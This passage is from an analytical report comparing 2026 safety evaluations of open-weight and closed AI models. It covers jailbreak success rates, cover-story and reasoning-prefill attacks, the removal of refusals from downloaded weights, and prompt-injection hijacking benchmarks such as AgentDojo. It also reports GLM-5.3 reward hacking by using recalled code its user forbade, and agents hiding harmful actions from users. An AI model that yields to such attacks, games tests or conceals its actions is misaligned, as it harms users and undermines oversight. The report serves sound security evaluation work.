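CAISI's May 2026 evaluation covered V4 Pro's capability and cost but included no jailbreak or hijacking results. That month, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the model's safeguards. Their paper, *Security Stress Test* (2026), reports that V4 Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but that their three jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain, from biological weapons to cyberattacks.

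The perfect refusal rate suggests that DeepSeek had trained V4-Pro to refuse these requests. Its failure under attack was therefore due to weak safeguards rather than a policy of permitting such answers. The model would have appeared completely safe in a test that used only direct requests. Struppek and colleagues also found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers under attack were not just empty agreement.

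One of the jailbreaks had circulated on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. Struppek and colleagues present this as a danger of open release, because nobody can patch downloaded copies. But they ran all their attacks through DeepSeek's official API, which the company can update at any time. DeepSeek could have trained the new model against a public jailbreak or blocked it with a filter on its own service, but it either didn't try or failed. The test included no closed model from another company, so it can't show how much better one would have resisted equally determined attackers.

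A comparison by Ubicloud, a cloud company, gives weak evidence that other open-weight developers did better than DeepSeek. It tested DeepSeek, two other open-weight models (Kimi and Nemotron) and Claude. The three models other than DeepSeek refused 96% to 99% of HarmBench prompts and resisted all the published attacks from JailbreakBench, another public test. Ubicloud called DeepSeek the one outlier. Developers can train against both benchmarks, as Ubicloud acknowledges, so the high scores may partly reflect such training.

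In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of the institute's shorter cyber tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI got past the refusals by retrying those tasks a few times. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's newsletter, AI Under Heaven, summarised this as a discovery that anyone can get around DeepSeek's cyber safeguards just by asking again.

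That summary overstates AISI's findings, because AISI measured what the models could do and reported no refusal rate. Its tasks cover skills that both attackers and defenders use, so a refusal could as easily be an error as a successful safeguard. In FAR.AI's test, V4-Pro refused openly harmful requests, including cyberattacks, until the researchers used a jailbreak.

Repeated attempts can still defeat a safeguard that works only some of the time. A model that refused a given task half the time, independently on each attempt, would have about a 97% chance of accepting it at least once in five tries. Someone running a downloaded model can make those tries with no provider watching.

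## Tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, 2026

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai, a Beijing company, as Zhipu AI in 2019. Cisco's November 2025 study included its open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air. On 16 June 2026 Z.ai released the weights of a much stronger model, GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) finished testing it on 8 July and published the results on 17 July. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

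CAISI called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". GLM-5.2 resisted some kinds of misuse well and others not at all.

| Test | What CAISI ran | GLM-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Overtly malicious cyber requests | 30 single prompts, plain and with the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most, both times |
| Exploit development by an agent | 10 tasks, up to 300 turns each | Refused none |
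| Sensitive biology questions | A private set, plain and with public jailbreaks | Answered more than American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models |
| Public hijacking attacks | 4 attacker tasks by 3 routes, with the best of 31 attacks | No successful hijack |
| Adaptive hijacking attacks | 1 attacker task by 1 route, with 5 automated searches | Resisted longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones |

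### Requests with and without a stated purpose

The 30 cyber requests cover planning attacks, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), sabotage and evading security tools, each with a stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 fully complied with only a small share of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reported the result for the most effective one. CAISI doesn't mention using separate requests to choose it, so the reported rate may be inflated, but GLM-5.2's compliance stayed low.

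CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, using a list of keywords for each request. The best jailbreak usually lowered the share of these keywords that appeared in GLM-5.2's answers, so an attacker who used it would tend to get less detail than one who simply asked. A wrong answer can contain all the right keywords, but the method does catch answers that agree to help but give no useful detail, which misled older graders.

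In 2025, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of the malicious requests in CAISI's evaluation under one common jailbreak. GLM-5.2 answered a far smaller share under the most effective of 30 jailbreaks, although the two evaluations may not have used the same requests. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended system prompt and no added filter, so the refusals came almost entirely from post-training. GLM-5.2 is Chinese and open-weight, like R1-0528, so neither trait prevents a developer from training refusals that hold up against public jailbreaks.

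The result has a narrow scope, however, because a real attacker could try all 30 jailbreaks on the same request.

GLM-5.2's refusals disappeared when the requests had no malicious label. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, an agent receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI gave the models ten of these tasks and counted how many messages each agent completed before it refused or a safeguard blocked it, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

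There were no refusals in the ten tasks, but the sample is so small that the Wilson interval allows a true refusal rate of up to 28%. The contrast with the overt requests is still clear, and CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with attacks "in the absence of overtly malicious framing".

An attacker has no reason to state a malicious purpose, so a low compliance rate on the 30 requests is weak evidence that the model would obstruct a careful attacker. But it is not obvious that GLM-5.2 should have refused the ExploitBench tasks, because refusing would also block security researchers, who build exploits to prove that a flaw is serious. CAISI's result doesn't show whether Z.ai trained the model to help with this work or failed to train it to refuse.

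### Biology questions and hijacked agents

CAISI's second safeguard test used a private set of biology questions that it describes as sensitive. This is a looser standard than in the cyber set, where the requests stated a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 answered the biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American models. As in the cyber test, public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

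The higher rate could reflect policy as well as weak training, because developers draw the line between ordinary and dangerous biology in different places. CAISI graded whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was accurate, so a detailed wrong answer counted against a model as much as a correct one. The test therefore measures willingness to answer, and it can't show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone who wanted to cause harm.

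CAISI measured agent hijacking with HijackEval, a private benchmark it built. The agent works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and CAISI plants an attack in one of those three places. The benchmark has four attacker tasks, so there are 12 combinations of task and place. For each combination and each model, CAISI chose whichever of 31 publicly available attacks worked best on one set of scenarios, then tested it on another set. Using separate sets removes the bias that affects the best-of-30 figure for jailbreaks.

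None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI gives no count of the scenarios, and the strength of a zero depends on that count. For zero successes in n trials, the upper Wilson limit simplifies to

z² / (n + z²),

which is 24% for 12 trials and about 4% for 100. CAISI probably ran many more than one scenario per combination, so the true rate against these attacks is likely to be low. Low ability is an unlikely explanation, since GLM-5.2 was stronger than the other open-weight models that did worse.

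Public attacks are also the easiest to train against, and CAISI's earlier hijacking experiment had shown that tailored attacks can work much better. CAISI therefore built a program for HijackEval that automatically searches for attacks tailored to each model. The program tests candidates one at a time, and CAISI tracks the success rate of the best one so far. CAISI ran the search five times per model and took the median.

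Every model faces the same program for the same number of candidates, which largely removes differences in attacker effort, though the program might still suit some models better than others. GLM-5.2 withstood more candidates than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. CAISI ran this search on only one attacker task and one route, so it has good reason to say only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

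### Filters on one side of the comparison

In these tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus had their public filters on, while GLM-5.2, DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 ran without filters, as they would on a private server. This difference affects what one can infer from the results about post-training.

Suppose an open model complies with a share g of harmful requests, a closed model would comply with a share u if its filters were off, and the filters stop a fraction f of those answers. The measured gap is then

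g − u(1 − f) = (g − u) + uf.

Only the term g − u comes from the models. Suppose the open model gives harmful answers to 40% of prompts (g), the closed model would do so for 30% without its filters (u), and the filters block 90% of those answers (f). The closed model's measured rate is then 3% and the gap is 37 points, of which 27 come from the filters and 10 from the models. As long as filters only remove harmful answers, the measured gap is an upper limit on how much worse the open model's trained behaviour is.

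The biology result is hard to interpret because specialised classifiers may account for much of the American models' lead. CAISI's favourable findings about GLM-5.2 are easier to interpret, because the model refused overt cyber requests and resisted public hijacking attacks without any filter. CAISI also ran all three Chinese open-weight models under the same conditions, so the differences among them are evidence about their training.

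For exploit development, CAISI's capability tests help separate the two layers. CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to reduce refusals but left their trained refusals in place. On the full ExploitBench, which measures the share of milestones a model reaches, GPT-5.5 then scored 40.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, against 21.4% for GLM-5.2. The American models could not have scored that high if they had refused most of the tasks.

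The trained refusals of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did not stop them from developing exploits either. When the public versions of these models block such work, the filters probably do most of the blocking. GLM-5.2's failure to refuse may therefore have less to do with worse post-training than with the lack of a service that applies such filters.

SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses AI risk, similarly found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the benchmark's tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that it couldn't finish. The result doesn't show whether Claude's training or Anthropic's filters caused the interruptions, because they look the same to a user. Testing capability and safety together can also mislead readers, because a closed model that stops partway gets a low capability score. Someone who reads only that score could conclude that GLM-5.2 is better at hacking.

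The British and American institutes avoided that problem in a joint test of Kimi K3, a later model from Moonshot, another Chinese developer, by evaluating the closed American models with system-level safeguards disabled. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations.

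One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps with their filters off. The joint test shows that no safeguard in Kimi K3 blocked the attack, and the same will be true for anyone who runs the downloaded weights. It doesn't show that Kimi K3's training is laxer than that of its American rivals, because they also went along with the attack once their filters were off.

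The institutes first published this assessment on 23 July 2026, when Moonshot had released Kimi K3 as a product and planned to release the weights by 27 July. They note that the model's hosting setup limited which tests they could run. CAISI had the GLM-5.2 weights on its own servers, but the institutes probably did not have Kimi K3's on theirs. If the host applied any filters, those did not stop the work either.

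### GLM-5.3 and its delayed release

Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports the company's warning that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that Z.ai needed two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai at first limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users under a "trusted access" programme.

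GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training. Z.ai writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training, and that GLM-5.3 more than doubles GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. Z.ai calls the capability "emergent", but Axios reports that the company had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Both can be true if practice in finding flaws also made the model much better at exploiting them.

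Outside testers have confirmed the increase. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October, and the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives the same result, with GLM-5.3 having more than twice the previous model's ability to develop exploits. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to then and put it about four months behind the American frontier, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). That frontier included models that only vetted users can access.

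GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so any difference in their refusals must come from post-training. Running CAISI's July safeguard tests on GLM-5.3 would show whether two more weeks of work had strengthened its refusals or heavy training on hacking tasks had weakened them.

The delay is a different kind of safeguard because it restricts access to the model without changing its behaviour. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts it with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Z.ai could check who its users were for two weeks. After that, anyone could download the model, and its trained refusals were the only remaining safeguard. The delay still gave the selected partners a head start in finding and fixing flaws.

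### Anthropic's report on a competitor's model

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". They report that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models.

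The range covers several quite different situations, which Kumari lists separately.

| Condition | GLM-5.3's response | Could a user do the same to a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct malicious request | Refused | Yes |
| Request with a misleading cover story | Engaged 64% of the time | Yes |
| User supplies the start of the model's reasoning | Engaged 92% of the time | Only if the provider allows it |
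| Refusals removed from the weights | Engaged every time | No |

The last column is an inference from how the two kinds of model work. It matters because the attacks at the top of the range aren't equally available against Claude. Outsiders can't alter Claude's weights, which Anthropic keeps private, so the 100% figure measures a consequence of open release and doesn't show how well Z.ai trained its model. The 64% figure is the closest to a like-for-like test of the two companies' safeguards, but the Claude models had Anthropic's full protection around them, while GLM-5.3 had only its training.

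"Engaged" is also a weaker result than "helped", since a model can start on a task and produce nothing useful. The rates may be imprecise as well. Both 64% and 92% are multiples of 4%, which would fit 25 attempts per condition. With 25 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for the 64% rate would run from about 45% to 80%. Even a 45% rate would be a serious weakness in GLM-5.3.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests even under the best of 30 public jailbreaks, while Anthropic found that a simple cover story worked on GLM-5.3 most of the time. GLM-5.3's new post-training may have weakened its refusals, but differences between the tests could also explain the result on their own. CAISI's requests kept a stated malicious purpose, whereas the cover story, which Kumari describes as an authorised security exercise, replaced it with a legitimate one. If GLM models refuse mainly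 in response to an openly malicious purpose, as CAISI's exploit tasks suggested, that would account for both results. This explanation is tentative because Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* instead describes the cover story as a form of role play.

A model can't check whether a claim of authorisation is true. Companies hire people to attack their own systems, and these testers would truthfully make the same claim. A provider can ask for identification, keep records and close accounts, as Z.ai could do during its two weeks of trusted access. Better post-training could make GLM-5.3 refuse more requests that rely on such claims, but it would also refuse more honest testers.

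GLM-5.3's training seems to have worked on direct harmful requests. Tom's Hardware reports that the official version refused them about as often as Anthropic's models did, and Kumari puts its refusal rate on harmful-request benchmarks above 90%. FAR.AI had found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro also refused direct requests firmly but resisted jailbreaks poorly.

Anyone with the downloaded weights can remove GLM-5.3's trained refusals. When Anthropic's researchers did this, the model's refusal rate fell to about 3% on one benchmark and 2% on another, according to Kumari, while its general scientific ability stayed about the same. Tom's Hardware reports 6% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for its smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. The two accounts could both be right if 6% is the average of Anthropic's three benchmarks, which would put the third at about 13%. Other developers had published altered copies within days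 of the release. The UK AI Security Institute has called the misuse risk from released weights "persistent and irreversible", as quoted in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

Tom's Hardware argues that fewer people have access to the dangerous capabilities than Anthropic implies. The full GLM-5.3 needs a cluster of about eight high-end graphics processors, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent. At 100 tokens a second, producing 100 million tokens would take 11 and a half days and cost $8,422. That calculation is correct for a cluster serving one stream of text, but operators normally spread the cost by running many streams at once. The smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, is also much cheaper. Anthropic used it to combine two known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, at a cost of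 $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Cost will stop some amateurs but is unlikely to stop an organised criminal group.

Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion. It sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and, according to Tom's Hardware, is considering a stock market listing. Tom's Hardware suggests that closed developers may be turning against open-weight models because they are losing customers to them, though it calls this speculation. On 17 August, three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also warned about open-weight models with strong cyber skills.

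Anthropic's findings on capability have independent support. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a difference well within chance. Anthropic also considers its results broadly in line with CAISI's. Its findings on safeguards have less support, and its wording is stronger than its data, because a model that refuses more than 90% of direct harmful requests has some safeguards, even if they fail easily. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders. Repeating the cover-story test with the Claude models' filters switched off would show how much of Anthropic's advantage comes from training, and Anthropic is one of the few organisations that could do this.

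### Irregular's attack scenarios

In October the security research company Irregular tested the official version of GLM-5.3, with its refusals intact, on 13 simulated attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, and refused none of the offensive tasks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) and The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* both report the results.

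According to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, a Swedish news report, Irregular modelled the scenarios on real incidents. The agent had to choose its own route, coordinate several dependent steps and find another way when a step failed. Two months earlier, in August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had become the first open-weight model to complete one of Irregular's scenarios.

GLM-5.3 refused in none of the 13 scenarios, which agrees with what CAISI found for GLM-5.2 on exploit development. The Wilson upper limit on its refusal rate is 23%, so it might occasionally refuse such work, but it clearly doesn't do so as a rule. It's less clear that this distinguishes GLM-5.3 from closed models. In separate tests that weren't identical, Irregular found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 12 of 12. To get those results, Irregular must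 have tested the two models in a form that allowed offensive work, so the scores are evidence of skill under those conditions and don't show what the public versions would do.

Irregular also found a problem unrelated to refusals. In another test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly used code it recalled from memory after the researchers told it not to. Recalled code contributed to about 80% of its successful runs in finding flaws planted in open-source software. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means reaching the desired result by breaking a rule that the test depends on.

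Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill at that task therefore came from memory, so a score based only on correct answers would overstate its ability to find new flaws. The result also matters to companies that use the model for ordinary work, because it ignored an instruction from its own user, not from an attacker. Irregular advises them to monitor the model's reasoning as well as its results. Someone who runs the weights privately can do that, since the reasoning appears on their own machine, but they have to set up the monitoring themselves.

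## Hijacking attacks on agents built on open and closed models

CAISI's 2025 hijacking tests included only one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, whose agents followed planted instructions 12 times as often as American agents did. Three 2026 studies covered more developers and had conflicting results on whether open models do worse.

### How AgentDojo scores a hijacking

The studies share a basic design with *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the framework CAISI used in its early hijacking experiment. AgentDojo has four simulated environments, each with invented data and tools for reading or changing it. A user task is an ordinary request, such as asking how many appointments the user has today. An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending the user's security code to an outside address. The testers plant the attacker's instruction in data that the agent will read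 while it works, and pair every user task with every injection task in the same environment.

| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

After each run, a short program checks the environment to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved, for example whether the email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a planted instruction that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. They report the attack success rate (ASR) alongside the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present and the share it completes correctly under attack.

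An attack counts as successful only if the agent completes every part of it. One injection task requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. OpenAI's GPT-4o often did only one of the two, so the attack success rate (ASR) on that task was 0%. In the Slack environment, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time.

Hijacking rates depend as much on the choice of attack as on the choice of task. In the experiment CAISI reported in January 2025, new attacks raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attack success rate from 11% to 81%. The attacks were developed only on office tasks, but they also succeeded in the other three environments. A hijacking rate therefore describes how a model responds to a particular set of attacks, so rates from different studies can't be ranked against each other.

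### Why a weak agent can look safe

Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to hijack. They suggest a simple reason, which is that a weak model often fails to carry out the attacker's task even after it has accepted the instruction. If an agent accepts a planted instruction with probability h, and then completes the planted task with probability c, the measured rate is

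ASR = h × c.

Suppose agent A accepts 60% of planted instructions but can complete only 30% of the tasks it accepts, while agent B accepts 25% and can complete 90%. Their attack success rates (ASR) are 18% and 22.5%, so agent A looks safer even though it accepts planted instructions more than twice as often. If A's developer released a stronger version that accepted planted instructions just as often but could complete 90% of the tasks, its ASR would triple to 54%.

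Testers can estimate c by giving the agent the attacker's task openly, as if the user had asked for it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo includes this check. Success on ordinary tasks is a rougher substitute, because the attacker's task may be easier or harder than the user's, but it can still show when an agent has a low ASR because it does very little.

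An agent can also look safe because it stops before it reaches the planted instruction. *INFUSE* (2026) reports an ASR of 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lowest of 19 models. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because a spending limit cut the model's runs short.

### The 2026 competition results

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public hijacking competition with the UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers, and CAISI contributed to the analysis. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3% of the total, and succeeded at least once against every model.

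Four of the models were open-weight: Moonshot's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, DeepSeek V3.1 and Meta's SecAlign 70B, which Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection. The other nine were closed. Closed models had both the lowest attack success rate, 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, and the highest, 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kimi K2's rate was 4.8%. The Claude and GPT models had notably lower rates than the other families, and the researchers describe the open-weight models as generally less robust.

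These rates look low partly because the competition set a stricter test than AgentDojo. In most scenarios the agent had to take the harmful action and also give the user a final answer that hid it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also met the final-answer requirement, which gives the 8.5%. Counting every failed draft as an attempt also lowers the rates. Participants hijacked Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario those models were tested on.

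After the competition, the researchers collected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all the models, plus two additional models. They ran 2,449 of the attacks against models without image support.

| Model | Weights | Share of re-run attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 16% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning on | open | 30% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning off | open | 35% |
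| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 45% |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | closed | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | open | 53% |

Both open models in the table, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 VL, did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Kimi K2 resisted more of the attacks than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nova 1 Premier, while Qwen3 VL resisted the fewest. In CAISI's HijackEval results for GLM-5.2, the closed American models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, also resisted longest.

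The competition could separate the effect of a model's training from that of any filters around it, which CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 could not, because the organisers asked providers to switch those filters off. If the providers did so, the Claude models' lead comes from their training. That is good evidence that model-level safeguards against hijacking can differ greatly between developers. It is weaker evidence of a difference between open and closed models, because the two most resistant families came from two companies, and Google's and Amazon's closed models had no clear lead over the open ones.

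Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anyone can develop attacks on a downloaded model without a provider watching, but these results suggest that those attacks would seldom work on the most resistant closed models.

Differences in the set-up make the ranking less exact. Three of the open models could not process images, so they skipped the scenarios in which an agent operates a graphical screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in those scenarios, with an attack success rate of 16.2%, compared with 8.9% when it used text-based tools. Without those scenarios it would still rank last, but by a smaller margin. Most models ran with reasoning off, but Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with it on. The 50 most active participants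 accounted for about 88% of the activity, although most models drew similar numbers of attackers.

General ability doesn't explain the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%, respectively. Across all the models, the correlation between science score and attack success rate was weak and not statistically significant. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also concludes that vulnerability did not vary uniformly with capability.

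The models date from 2025, so the figures may not apply to their successors. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan ran the competition again several times in 2026, most recently in August.

### GPT-OSS-120B on the DecodingTrust-Agent Platform

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) made a stronger claim about openness. It simulates more than 50 services, such as Gmail, PayPal and Slack, across 14 domains. An automated attacker searched for attacks that worked. The resulting benchmark has 1,998 indirect attacks, in which a third party hijacks the agent, and 1,878 direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker. The direct attacks are closer to jailbreaks, so only the indirect ones measure hijacking. Another 2,806 ordinary tasks measure ability.

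The researchers write that in the file-system domain, where agents manage files on a Linux computer, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B has a safety record "substantially weaker than all proprietary models", including GPT-5.2 on the same framework (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its steps). They take this as a sign of a persistent gap between open and closed models.

| Model | Framework | Weights | Direct ASR | Indirect ASR | Ordinary tasks completed |
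|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI Agents SDK | open | 70.0% | 32.8% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI Agents SDK | closed | 83.6% | 44.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI Agents SDK | closed | 84.0% | 37.5% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google ADK | closed | 73.5% | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | closed | 22.6% | 17.6% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | closed | 26.2% | 1.2% | 83.3% |

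These figures contradict the claim. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro all had higher rates than GPT-OSS-120B under both kinds of attack. Only the two Claude models in the table had lower rates, and the gap between them and the other models is larger than the gap between open and closed models.

The capability confound could still favour GPT-OSS-120B, since it completed fewer ordinary tasks. As a rough correction, dividing each model's indirect ASR by the share of ordinary tasks it completed gives about 53% for GPT-OSS-120B and 55% for GPT-5.2. But the same division gives an impossible figure of more than 100% for GPT-OSS-120B's direct ASR. The attackers' tasks must therefore have been easier for it than the ordinary ones, so the correction shouldn't be taken literally.

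Results from other domains are mixed. In customer relationship management, GPT-OSS-120B completed only 4.2% of ordinary tasks and had an indirect ASR of 9.3%, against 72.7% and 66.4% for GPT-5.2. Because it completed so few tasks, its low ASR there is weak evidence of resistance. In telecom, GPT-OSS-120B completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks and GPT-5.2 completed 71.8%. GPT-OSS-120B had the higher ASR, at 53.1% against 43.3%. In office workflows, GPT-OSS-120B completed 56.8% of ordinary tasks but had an ASR of only 7.2%, against 63.1% for GPT-5.2. Lack of ability can't easily explain so large a difference.

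The way Chen and colleagues chose their attacks may explain some of the difference. They optimised attacks against a surrogate agent, such as GPT-5.1 on OpenAI's framework, and then used the same attacks on every model. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 probably share weaknesses with GPT-5.1, so the test may have been harder for them than for models trained differently. The comparison with GPT-OSS-120B is therefore a poor test of whether openness makes a model more or less vulnerable to hijacking.

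The main results include just one other open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which ran on a framework called OpenClaw. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 ran on the same framework, so this is a cleaner comparison. Across all 14 domains the results were:

| Model on OpenClaw | Weights | Direct ASR | Indirect ASR | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | open | 59.6% | 41.7% | 83.3% |
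| GPT-5.2 | closed | 38.6% | 35.6% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 28.9% | 17.7% | 86.3% |

V4-Pro had the highest ASR under both kinds of attack, and its ability was similar to that of the closed models, so a difference in ability can't account for the gap. This is the study's best evidence of a difference between open and closed models, but it comes from one open model, from a developer whose models had already done badly in other tests. A claim about open-weight models in general would need results for Qwen, Kimi and GLM as well.

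The framework also has a large effect. GPT-5.2 had a direct ASR of 58.8% and an indirect ASR of 46.7% on OpenAI's framework, compared with 38.6% and 35.6% on OpenClaw. The 20-point change in the direct rate is about as large as the gap between V4-Pro and GPT-5.2. Chen and colleagues suggest that some frameworks send several tool calls at once, so the agent carries out a harmful action before it refuses.

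### Smaller open models in INFUSE

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues tested more open-weight models, but only small ones. Their benchmark gives agents 40 command-line tasks and hides attacks in files, configuration settings and program output. Seven of the 19 models were open-weight, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The open models' ASRs ranged from 10.4% to 29.9%, and those of the 12 closed models from 3.2% to 41.9%. Averaging the published rates gives 20.2% for the open models and 19.2% for the closed ones.

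The average gap is negligible, but the two groups differ in age and size, and none of the large open models was included. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed only moderately with human reviewers and tended to miss successful attacks.

Hijacking rates did not consistently rise or fall with ability. Llama 3.2 3B completed 17.5% of ordinary tasks, but its attack success rate (ASR) was 29.9%, the third highest. Some planted tasks probably needed only a command or two, so even a weak agent could finish them. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs and still had an ASR of 26.3%, because it often treated the planted instructions as part of the job.

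Nguyen, Guo and colleagues ran their main tests in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple existing framework. They also replayed 456 attacks that had worked there in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, using the same models. Only 102 (22.4%) worked again. Some would have failed on a second try in any framework, so the change of tools doesn't account for the whole drop.

People who run an open-weight model can add some protection themselves. On a set of attacks chosen because they worked well, prompts that explicitly warned against planted instructions cut the average attack success rate (ASR) of five models from 58.2% to 14.3%. Two open-weight filter models, Qwen Guard and Llama Guard, left it at about 44%. The warnings also made some models complete fewer tasks, such as Gemma 3 12B, whose completion rate fell by 16.9 points.

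## Open and closed models from the same developer

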